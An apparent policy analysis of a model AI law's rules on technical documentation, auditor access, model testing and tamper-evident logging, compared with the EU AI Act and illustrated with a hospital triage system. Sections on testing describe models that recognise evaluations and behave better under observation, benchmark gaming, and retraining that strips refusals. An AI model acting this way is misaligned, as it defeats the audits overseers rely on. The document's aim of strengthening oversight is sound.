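Much of the annex matches article 19.5, but some of its additions would greatly help an auditor. The developer must explain its main design choices and trade-offs, and state how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people it is meant for. It must also include test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed, so an auditor knows whom to question about a missing test. The annex also covers cybersecurity and changes over the system's life. The last three points, which the Dresden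 data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, are the technical standards that the developer applied (or a detailed description of what it did instead), the declaration of conformity, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. If the triage software is also a medical device, one file serves both sets of rules.

Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, small and medium-sized firms and "small mid-caps", which have just outgrown that category, may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form. The European Commission has to draw up the form, and notified bodies must accept it. This reduces the burden on start-ups, but a company with thirty employees can still sell a triage system to forty hospitals and put as many patients at risk as a larger firm could, so it matters a lot what the form leaves out.

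Article 18 of the Act requires the developer to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Article 19.5 of the model law sets no period, so a company could delete the file once it stopped selling the product, and a patient who sued later might find nothing to examine. The EU rule leaves a smaller gap, because its ten years run from the start of the system's life. A hospital that installs the triage system in 2028 and still uses it in 2039 could be running software whose file the company was free to destroy. The Omnibus postponed the Act's documentation duties, among others.

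### Weights, source code and raw training data

Article 19.5 mentions neither source code nor weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them has a working copy of the model. The article requires only a description of the training data, so the company would have to state how many patient records it used and how it cleaned them, but it could keep the records to itself. It would have to disclose hyperparameters only "within general limits", which gives it plenty of room to leave things out.

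Other clauses suggest that Kostenko wanted more. Article 8.3 requires developers to make the algorithm's logic reproducible, including "model parameters", a term that normally covers weights. Chapter 30, on AI in the courts, requires suppliers to place "models, scales, configurations" in escrow, where a third party holds a copy in case of a dispute or the end of support. "Scales" is probably a mistranslation of "weights", because the Ukrainian word *ваги* can mean either.

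On an ordinary reading, though, a dossier describes a system and does not include its weights and code, so a company that refused to hand them over under article 19.2 would have the better argument. This matters because the weights, code and raw records can each contain something the descriptions omit. The source code would contain the rule about missing blood pressure readings even if the engineers forgot to include it in the diagram. The raw records might show that one hospital had coded patients as "chest pain, discharged" even though they came back the next day with a heart attack, in which case the system learned from wrong answers.

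The EU Act sets stricter conditions for access to source code than for access to documentation and data. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, developers must give regulators full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the regulators need them for their work. Where appropriate, regulators can use a remote connection with security safeguards. A regulator can get source code only by making a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems and tests and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

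Notified bodies have similar rights under Annex VII. They can see the data sets where necessary, and the trained model and its relevant parameters when all other reasonable means have failed. The Omnibus keeps these rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so a notified body that assessed the triage system as a medical device could, as a last resort, examine its weights.

This order makes sense because most questions about a ranking can be answered without the source code, and because it gives developers a reason to write good documentation. But it may be slow. After the missed heart attack, a regulator would have to work through the documents and data first, possibly while the system kept ranking patients.

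### Who may ask for the file

Under article 19.5, state bodies receive the full documentation, users receive what they need for safe and informed use, and "victims" receive what they need to protect their rights. The table compares these levels of access with the EU's and adds readers whom article 19.5 does not mention.

| Reader | Model law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The documentation in full | Documentation and data sets; source code as a last resort |
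| Outside auditor | "Full technical dossier" under article 19.2, but not listed in article 19.5 | Notified bodies have access; other auditors have no right of their own |
| Operator | Not listed, unless it counts as a user | Instructions for use |
| Injured person | What they need to protect their rights | An explanation of certain decisions, but not the file |
| Public | System card and an entry in a transparency register | For most listed high-risk systems, an entry in an EU database |

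The most serious problem is that article 19.5, which lists everyone entitled to the file, omits independent auditors. A developer could cite that list to refuse an auditor's request. The auditor would answer that article 19.2 deals specifically with audits and grants full access. The opening text of chapter 19 adds to the uncertainty by giving the competent authorities the full file "for the purposes of supervision, audit and certification". A developer might conclude that only an official, or an auditor sent by an official, may read it.

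The auditor has the better case, because a right to the full dossier would mean little if article 19.5 took it away. But an auditor who has to win that argument before starting work will lose weeks. An extra line in article 19.5 would settle the matter by stating that independent auditors receive the full dossier, for the purposes of the audit and under a duty of confidentiality.

As a "user", the hospital could demand only what it needs to use the triage system safely, which may be less than article 13.1 obliges it to show auditors. The term "state bodies" is much broader. Read literally, it would let the tax office request the system's training details, although the opening text mentions only competent authorities.

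To show that the system was at fault, the woman with the heart attack would probably want the risk map, the results for women and the description of the version in use that night. The company could reply that a two-page summary was enough. What she can see depends on who decides what she needs, and Article 19.5 sets no deadline or procedure for settling the disagreement. It also requires the documentation to be "properly published", which is hard to reconcile with limiting what users and victims may see.

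### The data room

The model law handles confidential material much more carefully in its rules for the courts. Article 3.1 defines a "data room", which gives the court, the parties and experts controlled access to confidential information about how an AI system works. The room's operator must log every action, and readers may not disclose the material or use it for purposes the law doesn't specify. Chapter 30 calls the same arrangement a "safe room".

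If a court uses an AI system to analyse evidence and the defendant asks how it works, the system's operator has ten days to provide the information, or 48 hours in urgent proceedings. The operator may supply copies or admit the defendant to the safe room. It may refuse only to protect a secret that the law recognises, and must still provide a general account detailed enough for the defence. The defendant's experts get time to study the documentation and logs, and may question the supplier about its methods, data and metrics. If the operator withholds access without good reason, the court can give the system's output less weight or exclude it. The court can also order an expert examination at the state's expense if the defendant cannot afford one.

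The woman suing the hospital could not easily use any of this. Chapter 30 applies to AI systems that courts and prosecutors use as tools, but the triage system would be the subject of her lawsuit. The definition of the data room has the same limit because it appears among the definitions for AI in the justice system.

The data room could also serve auditors outside the courts. Companies up for sale already use data rooms to let bidders read contracts and accounts. The main difficulty is that the developer, unlike a court, is not neutral. If the triage company ran the room, it would see from the access log which documents worried the auditor, and it could prepare its answers or tidy up other files. The regulator or an independent host should therefore keep the log, and open it only if somebody suspects a leak.

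The ban on disclosure would also need an exception. If an auditor reads in the data room that the company knew about the poor results for women, the auditor must be free to tell the regulator and to cite enough evidence in the report for others to check the finding.

Penalties are harder to transfer, because there is no evidence to exclude outside a courtroom. The opening text of chapter 31 bans the use of any AI system that cannot undergo "a full-fledged independent audit". That would put pressure on the developer, but the hospital could lose its triage system because a supplier refused to cooperate. It would be better to refuse certification for new sales first and to suspend existing systems only if the auditor had reason to suspect danger.

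Chapter 30 requires every contract for a court's AI system to give the customer both a right to audit and access to the complete documentation. The hospital could use the same clause in its purchase contract, so that the company would know before the sale what it had to disclose.

### When part of the system comes from another company

Suppose the next version of the triage system uses a language model from another company to read the nurse's free-text notes. The triage company never saw how that model was trained, so its dossier lacks that information. Article 19.5 has no rule for components made by other companies.

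The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare separate documents for regulators, companies and the public. Under article 53, a developer must document the model's architecture, training process, data sources, computing resources and evaluation results, and provide this file on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Companies that build on the model receive information about its capabilities and limits, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless they pose systemic risks. Unlike the rules for high-risk systems, these duties have applied since August 2025, though developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

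The triage company and its supplier must also agree in writing on the information and technical access that the triage company needs to comply with the Act. If the agreement covers little, an outside auditor of the triage system will see only what the supplier chose to share. Regulators can request information from the AI Office, but independent auditors have no equivalent right. Under the Act's 2024 wording, which Springlex reproduces, a regulator that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model can ask the Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

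The law also treats the hospital as the new developer if it substantially modifies the triage system, for example by retraining it on data from its own patients. Under the European Union's amended rules, the original company must then provide sufficient technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and ways it fails, and allow targeted access for testing. Kostenko's law would benefit from a similar rule, because hospitals adapt the software they buy.

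### Trade secrets and security

The triage company has good reason to worry about who reads its file. A competitor could learn from the loss function, the data sources and the cleaning methods, which may have taken years to work out. Outside auditors are a particular concern because they may soon work for a rival, and even an honest auditor will remember good ideas from the file.

A trade secret can stay protected when it is shown to someone who must keep it confidential, which partly answers the concern about disclosure. EU law protects information as a trade secret as long as it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A supervised reading under a confidentiality agreement is compatible with all three conditions, and companies routinely show sensitive papers to tax inspectors and medicines regulators. This argument is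 stronger for regulators than for commercial auditors, who would also need rules about working for competitors.

Article 8.2 of the model law makes documentation available only within limits that protect trade secrets and security. It names nobody to decide what those limits are, so in practice the developer would decide. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that a company relying on trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Trade secrecy is a good reason to control who reads a dossier but a poor reason to prevent an audit, so a regulator could settle disputes between developers and auditors in the same way.

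The security objection is stronger. A risk map is partly a list of weaknesses that an attacker would find useful. Stolen weights are worse, because the thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards and nobody can recall the copy. Every additional reader is another person an attacker can bribe or hack. If state bodies hold full files on every high-risk system in the country, their archive becomes an obvious target.

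The usual reply is that auditors can read and test without taking copies. The EU Act applies this principle to police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop certain high-risk systems themselves. Under article 78, their technical documentation stays on their premises, and only regulatory staff with the right security clearance may consult it. Article 78 also requires regulators to keep developers' information confidential, and the European Commission's text of article 74 applies that duty to everything regulators obtain under article 74. Article 19.5 of the model law gives state bodies the whole file without requiring them to keep it confidential, which is a serious omission.

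Raw patient records need the most protection, because the secrets in them belong to the patients, not the company. An auditor rarely has to read them one by one. To check how the triage system learned about chest pain, the auditor could query the company's secure server and receive only totals, such as how many women over fifty arrived with vague chest symptoms and how many of them turned out to have had a heart attack. A count of one may identify a patient in a small town, so somebody other than the company would have to check each result before it left the server.

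## Are documents enough, or must auditors test the system themselves?

The dossier is the triage company's own account of its product. An auditor can read it to check whether the company documented everything the law requires and whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. But somebody outside the company has to run the system to find out whether it behaves as described.

### What a careful reader can find

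METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, has reviewed several of the risk reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, writes about its own systems. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the answers were poor evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and framing, and partly because its earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

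An auditor could catch the same kind of mistake in the triage dossier. If the company bases its claim that the system is safe for women on eleven patients, the auditor can see the problem without running the software.

Reading documents helps much less with anything the company left out or never knew. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". If the triage company never compared men and women with the same symptoms, even an honest and complete dossier would not show the fault.

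### Four kinds of direct access

In the simplest kind of access, which researchers call black-box access, the auditor can only query the system. She enters invented patients and reads the ranking. She could enter a 58-year-old man with nausea and an aching jaw, then change only the sex. If the man ranks second and the woman sixth, she has found a fault missing from the dossier because the company never made the comparison.

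With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the system's internal scores. Suppose the triage system scores each patient for urgency but shows the nurse only the resulting order. The man scores 0.81 and the woman 0.62. On a quiet night, with nobody else above 0.5, whichever of them was in the queue would come first, so an auditor who saw only the ranking would find nothing wrong. On a busy night, with one patient above 0.81 and seven between the two scores, the man would be second and the woman ninth. An auditor without the scores could discover this by trying many queues, but an auditor with them could see the difference after testing one pair of patients.

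White-box access means full access to the weights. The auditor can calculate how a small change in any input would alter the score, examine the signals inside the model, and retrain a copy. Suppose the language model that reads the nurse's notes has learned to treat the word "anxious" as a sign of low urgency, because staff at other hospitals often wrote it about patients they sent home. With the weights, the auditor can search directly for the words that lower the score most, whereas with only queries and scores she would have to guess the word.

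Retraining matters more for general-purpose chatbots. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain the knowledge, and brief retraining may remove the refusal. If it does, the auditor knows that anyone who stole the weights could remove it too. She can also check whether the file she tested is the one running at the hospital by comparing their digital fingerprints. With queries alone, she would have to trust the company's claim that both were the same version.

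The weights contain no record of tests that the company ran and then dropped, so the auditor needs access to staff and internal records to find out about them. Suppose the engineers removed 400 "incomplete" records from the test data, and most of them belonged to women whom doctors had sent home without a heart trace. The published results would be correct for the remaining patients. No experiment on the finished model would reveal the deletion, but an engineer might mention it if asked.

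The order is a little misleading, because an auditor can have the last kind of access without the first. An auditor who interviewed every engineer but never entered a patient's details into the system would still miss the case of the woman with the aching jaw.

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) therefore proposes three audits that inform each other. One examines the developer's organisation, another examines the model before anyone builds a product on it, and a third follows each product while people use it. The company that supplies the language model could pass the first two without anyone learning how the model interprets a nurse's abbreviations, which only an audit of the product at the hospital would cover. Mökander and colleagues also warn against expecting an audit to certify a system as "ethical" in a universal sense, since people disagree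 about what counts as harm and many statistical definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other.

### The argument that queries are insufficient

The best-known case for giving auditors more than query access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They argued that auditors who can only query a model have little basis for predicting how it will respond to untried inputs, and cannot study the parts of a system separately. Explanations based on queries alone are often unreliable and do little to help developers fix faults. With access to the weights, auditors can run stronger attacks, look for the internal causes of a failure and find abilities that training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documentation, data, code and the results of the company's own tests.

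This argument is strongest when an audit finds nothing. A few hundred queries can prove that the triage system treats women worse, and the company can't dismiss that finding because the auditor never saw the weights. But if the same queries reveal no problem, there may be none, or the auditor may have tested the wrong patients. Most clients hire an auditor hoping for a clean report, so they will want to rely on query access for the result it supports least. Access to the weights doesn't fully solve this, because nobody can yet work out everything a large model does from its internals.

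Casper and colleagues anticipated the objection that weights might leak, and suggested technical, physical and legal safeguards. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) deals with the security of remote examinations. In such examinations, the weights stay on the company's server and only the result of each test comes out, as with the supervised queries on patient records. This works well for tests the auditor can plan in advance. It is slower when the auditor finds something odd and wants to follow it up, especially if the company has to approve each new request.

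For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, which the public cannot use. This access included the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers. That reasoning may include a harmful answer even when the final answer is harmless, and an evaluator who sees only the final answer would miss this. The companies took part voluntarily in the month-long pilot.

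Brundage and colleagues (2026) shifted attention from the auditor's access to how much confidence an audit can justify. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Such a scale would help buyers of audits, because a report based on two days of queries and one based on three months inside the company can now both be called an "independent audit".

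Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. This is a serious problem for audits of frontier models, and deeper access alone won't solve it. It matters less for the triage system, because a hospital can eventually find out which patients had heart attacks and compare that with the ranking.

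### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the system behaves as it does in ordinary use. Some advanced models can detect signs of a test, such as an unusually tidy scenario or a question that resembles a published benchmark, and may then behave differently.

Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10% of real conversations but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the auditor will measure a failure rate of 1%. Running more tests of the same kind will only make this wrong estimate more precise. Test recognition mainly makes good results less trustworthy. A bad result is still informative, because the chatbot gave dangerous advice even under observation.

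Software can behave differently during a test without having intentions. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the pattern of a laboratory emissions test and reduced the exhaust fumes only then. Training can have a similar effect on AI models without anyone planning it. Alignment benchmarks are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether good scores reflect good behaviour or training that taught the model to game the benchmark.

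Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by using real past cases with the names removed. They can also compare test results with records of ordinary use, or use the weights to look for internal signs that the system has recognised a test. In the triage system, the part that turns numbers into a ranking is unlikely to recognise a test, but the language model that reads nurses' notes might, since invented notes tend to be neater than real ones.

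### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 illustrates that internal access can add a lot, though little of what it adds may reach the public. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so outsiders should examine the material and publish reasoned conclusions.

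METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the scores covered unreleased models, but that METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

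So METR had access to staff and records but did not query the unreleased models. That was reasonable for a question about the pace of research, but it would have been a poor basis for deciding whether one of those models was safe to release.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. These are tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. The benchmark evidence comes from a composite score that combines many tests, and the estimate depends heavily on how one analyses it:

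| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Composite score, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Composite score, other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Composite score with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The interviews help explain this uncertainty. Brinsa reports that one researcher used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much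 of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may reveal little about more complex work.

The most telling discovery came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the threshold of two.

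METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect that they had crossed it.

Readers of METR's assessment are in a similar position, though, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose where the redactions affected its findings. A table in the assessment lists the subjects of the missing evidence, but readers can't see the numbers. According to Bot Mutiny, the subjects include key intermediate measures, estimates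 of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The redactions matter more because, as METR writes, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. From the same material, another expert might have credited AI with 40% of the acceleration instead of 80%, and nobody outside can test that. There is also a gap unrelated to redaction. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe.

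White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused the British parliament's request for the unredacted report in a letter of 4 December 2026 to the chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. White broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

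Anthropic has a good reason to keep the figures from competitors, but that reason is weaker for a public body that could read them in a data room under a duty of confidentiality. In a voluntary audit, the company decides who may check the auditor. A compulsory audit should at least let the regulator see the evidence behind the published conclusion.

### What the model law lets auditors test

Three provisions of the model law require more than documents. Article 8.2 requires developers and operators to make "interfaces for testing AI solutions" available, within the limits of trade secrets and security. Article 8.3 requires developers to create independent access interfaces through which "ethical and legal auditors" can reach the system's results and verify compliance. Article 9.2 requires tests before launch and in the field, including worst-case scenarios, peak loads and unusual situations.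 An independent accredited body must verify these tests.

Together, these provisions probably amount to query access. "Results" most naturally means outputs, so under article 8.3 alone the triage company could just show the auditor last month's rankings. She would need the testing interface in article 8.2 to enter patients of her own. Kostenko lists "model parameters" among the things a developer must record, but not among those the auditors' interface must provide. The three provisions give auditors no right to see internal scores, retrain a copy of the system or interview engineers. Article 13.1 comes closest to giving access to internal records, since it requires organisational information, but it binds the hospital, which has few of the records that matter.

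Article 8.3 oddly gives its interface to ethical and legal auditors but not to the technical auditors that article 5.1 calls for, who would know best how to use it. "Verify" in article 9.2 could mean repeating the company's tests or only checking the signatures on the test report. Repeating even fifty randomly chosen tests would provide much better evidence than reading the whole report.

The gap between an auditor's task and the means to carry it out is widest in Article 6.4. It requires audits of large-scale generative systems before launch and periodically afterwards, by teams that include experts in human rights, information security and the psychology of influence. The auditors must assess how far a system's content could manipulate people or change public opinion, look for biases in the data and algorithms, and check the protection of privacy and copyright. If they find a high risk,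 they can demand that the operator shut the system down, block it temporarily or change its architecture.

That is a remarkable power for an outside auditor, yet article 6.4 doesn't mention access to the system. An audit team could hardly judge whether a chatbot shifts political opinions without questioning it thousands of times and probably running experiments with volunteers. To demand a different architecture responsibly, the team would need to know that the architecture caused the problem, which often requires access to the weights. A company would have good grounds to object to a shutdown order based only on queries.

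A legislature could fill most of these gaps through article 8.7, under which the regulator sets transparency standards for different risk categories. The standards could let auditors query ordinary chatbots. For high-risk systems, auditors could also see internal scores and test records and conduct interviews. If other tests could not settle a serious question, auditors would get access to the model's weights on a secure server.-Full access for every audit would be simpler to write into law, but it would create security risks and costs that aren't justified for a simple appointment-booking chatbot.

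### Government access in the EU and the United States

Article 92 of the EU AI Act is more specific about access, but it gives that access to the European Commission, not to ordinary auditors. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are insufficient to establish whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines, which under article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

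Under the Act's 2024 timetable, this power has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 92 doesn't name weights, though "further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to include them. In the hospital's case, the power would cover the general-purpose language model inside the triage system but not the ranking software built around it. It is also meant for investigating when something seems wrong, so a model could go for years without an evaluation. Kostenko's text provides for regular audits, but its article 8.3 sets no deadline for opening the interface and doesn't specify what an auditor can do through it.

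In the United States, giving the government access to a model before release is formally voluntary. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July, so a developer might hesitate to refuse access.

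Thirty days is enough for many queries but short for an investigation like METR's, which took eleven weeks. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic separately promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding details of the government's own testing in early November, so outsiders cannot tell whether government testers get more than query access.

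## What must the logs record, and how are they protected and kept?

An auditor can test how the triage system behaves during the audit, but she needs a record from the night of the missed heart attack to find out what it did then. Kostenko requires such records in at least eight clauses, which differ on what the log must contain and how long it must be kept.

### The model law's logging clauses

| Clause | Systems | What the log must contain | How long to keep it |
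|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1(41) | Those used "in a case" | Model and version, time, task, short description of the input, human response | Not stated |
| 12.2 | High-risk | Decisions, including unusual or wrong behaviour | The system's whole life cycle |
| 13.2 | All | Decisions, actions, changes, training data sets | Not stated |
| 18.4 | High-risk | All actions and all interactions with users | Not stated |
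| 19.2 | All | Key parameters, events, configuration changes, data used, human interventions | Not stated |
| 19.5 | High-risk | Links between inputs, intermediate calculations and results | Not stated |
| 30.1 and 30.2 | Those used in courts | Time, version, installation, task, summary of the input, result, human decision | At least five years after the proceedings end |

The words "in a case" suggest that Kostenko wrote Article 3.1(41) for the courts, although it looks like a definition for the whole law. The definition omits the system's output. A log that met only this definition would show that somebody asked the system to rank the woman, but not that it ranked her ninth. The definition ends with whether someone considered or rejected "a human recommendation", which must be a slip, because everywhere else people judge the system's recommendations. Article 30.2 gets both points right,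 but it applies only to courts.

The retention period in article 12.2 is oddly longer for early logs than for late ones, because it ends with the system's life cycle. Under article 3.1(5), that cycle ends when the system is decommissioned and destroyed. If the hospital uses the triage system for ten years, it must keep the log of a patient from the first month for ten years, but it could delete the log of a patient from the last month within weeks, even though the second patient has just as much reason to want the record. The court rule works better because its five years start when the person's own case ends. A hospital rule could similarly start from the end of treatment.

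### One entry, field by field

No single clause lists every field an auditor would want, so the sample below combines fields from several clauses. It records the moment the system ranked the woman with the heart attack.

| Field | Sample entry | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 | None |
| Time | 14 March, 01:42:07 | 3.1(41), 30.2 |
| Installation | Emergency department, server 2 | 30.2 |
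| Version and settings | Model 4.2, rule set 11 | 3.1(41), 19.2 |
| Task | Rank waiting patients by urgency | 3.1(41), 30.2 |
| Patient | P-7F3K | None |
| Input | Woman, 61; "chest discomfort, anxious"; pulse 96; no blood pressure reading | 19.2 |
| Intermediate results | Score 0.57, fourth in the queue; rule for missing blood pressure then moved her down | 19.5 |
| Output | Ninth of eleven | 30.2 |
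| Other patients | Link to the queue at 01:42:07 | None |
| Human action | None yet | 19.2 |
| Seals | Code of the previous entry; code of this entry | 18.4, loosely |

Without the intermediate results, an auditor would probably blame the model for the ninth place, even though a fixed rule caused most of the delay.

The record links to the queue because a patient's rank depends on everyone else waiting. Ninth of eleven might be reasonable on a night with eight serious injuries. But the link also connects the record of one patient's wait to ten other people's medical details, which makes it harder to show her the record later.

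At 01:42, the software can record only "none yet" for human action. If a nurse moves the woman up at 04:40, the log needs a new entry with the same patient code. It should also record when a nurse opens the queue and leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the log would look the same whether the nurse checked the ranking and agreed with it or never looked at it.

Changes to the system need their own log entries. The Australian Government's *Statement 4*, part of its technical standard for AI in public agencies, suggests recording who made a modification, under what authority and why, along with the system version. Article 19.2 requires a record only of the configuration change itself. If a technician had switched on the blood pressure rule the week before, the hospital would want to know who had approved it.

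### How a hash chain exposes a change

Anyone with the right password can edit an ordinary log file. After the heart attack, the company might want to change "ninth" to "second", and the hospital might want to add a false record that a nurse reviewed the queue at three o'clock. Article 18.4 calls for hashing and digital signatures, and article 19.5 for protection against forgery. Neither describes a method, but a hash chain is a common one.

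A hash function H turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. For a good function such as SHA-256, there is no publicly known practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, the code works as a seal, and the software computes each entry's seal from the entry and the seal before it:

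h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the entry, h(i) is its seal and h(i−1) is the previous seal. The first entry has no previous seal, so the software uses a fixed value, h(0).

A toy function multiplies the previous seal by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last three digits. Each entry is a patient's number followed by their place in the queue, so the entry for patient 41 in ninth place is 419. The starting value is 100.

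| Entry | Original log | Seal | Log with the first entry forged | Seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patient 41 ranked ninth (forged: second) | 7 × 100 + 419 = 1,119 | 119 | 7 × 100 + 412 = 1,112 | 112 |
| 2. Patient 42 ranked third | 7 × 119 + 423 = 1,256 | 256 | 7 × 112 + 423 = 1,207 | 207 |
| 3. Patient 41 moved to first | 7 × 256 + 411 = 2,203 | 203 | 7 × 207 + 411 = 1,860 | 860 |

If a forger changes "ninth" to "second" but leaves the seals unchanged, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 112 for the first entry, while the log shows 119. If the forger replaces that seal too, the calculation for the second entry gives 207, while the log shows 256. Correcting the second seal causes a mismatch in the third. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every seal to the end of the log, which changes the last one from 203 to 860.

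With the toy function, a forger could also adjust a later entry until the last seal was 203 again, but SHA-256 makes that impractical.

Article 18.4 doesn't require the hashes to be chained, so a hospital that hashed each entry separately could claim to comply. A forger could then alter an entry by recomputing only its hash, or remove an entry without affecting the others. The drafters could prevent this by requiring each hash to depend on the previous one.

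### What a valid chain can still hide

A chain protects only the entries the software wrote. If the logging service crashed at midnight and restarted at two, the entries before and after the gap would still form a valid chain, but the woman's ranking would be missing. Entry numbers don't help, since the software never gave her ranking a number. One remedy is to write an entry every minute even when nothing happens, so that an outage leaves a visible gap. Another is to compare the log with a record that the triage system does not control. If the reception desk registered 63 patients that night and the log contains 61, two patients are missing from the log.

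The chain protects false entries just as it protects true ones. A nurse may type 16 instead of 61, or the software may report version 4.2 from an old settings file while version 4.3 is running. Only a comparison with an outside source, such as the patient's admission form or the fingerprint of the installed model, can reveal the mistake.

Somebody could also delete entries from the end of the log. In the toy example, the first two entries still form a valid chain without the third, so an auditor could not tell that the log had ever recorded the move to first place.

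The most serious weakness is that the hospital runs the software that computes the seals. It can change the woman's entry, recompute the seals from there on and hand the auditor a flawless chain that ends in 860. An ordinary computer could do this for a year's log in less than a minute. Digital signatures don't prevent such a change if the hospital holds the signing key, because it can sign the new version too. So a chain kept entirely in-house mostly protects against tampering by outsiders and junior staff, and does little to stop the hospital itself or a company that runs the log for it.

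### Seals lodged with an outsider

The remedy is to give the latest seal regularly to someone the log's owner does not control. If the hospital gave seal 203 to the regulator and later presented a log ending in 860, the regulator would know that someone had altered an earlier entry. The same check exposes a log that stops at 256. The regulator doesn't need to store any patient records for this. A SHA-256 seal is 32 bytes, so a hospital that sent one every hour would send about 280 kilobytes a year.

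The interval between seals matters because the owner can still rewrite any entry that no lodged seal covers yet. With hourly seals, the hospital would have had 18 minutes after 01:42 to change the woman's entry unnoticed, before anyone knew there was anything to hide. With a seal every midnight, it would have had more than 22 hours, and she was in intensive care well before that time ran out.

A regulator or a commercial timestamping service is a better choice of outsider than the software company, because it has less of a stake. The software company and the hospital will probably blame each other after an accident, but sometimes both would benefit from the same forgery. The outsider should sign each seal with its own key and add the time, so that the hospital can also prove that it did not tamper with anything.

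Kostenko's text has no such requirement. Adding one would take very little effort and would make the other logging rules much more credible. It would not ensure that the entries were true or complete, so the auditor would still have to compare the log with the reception desk's list.

### The EU's six-month minimum

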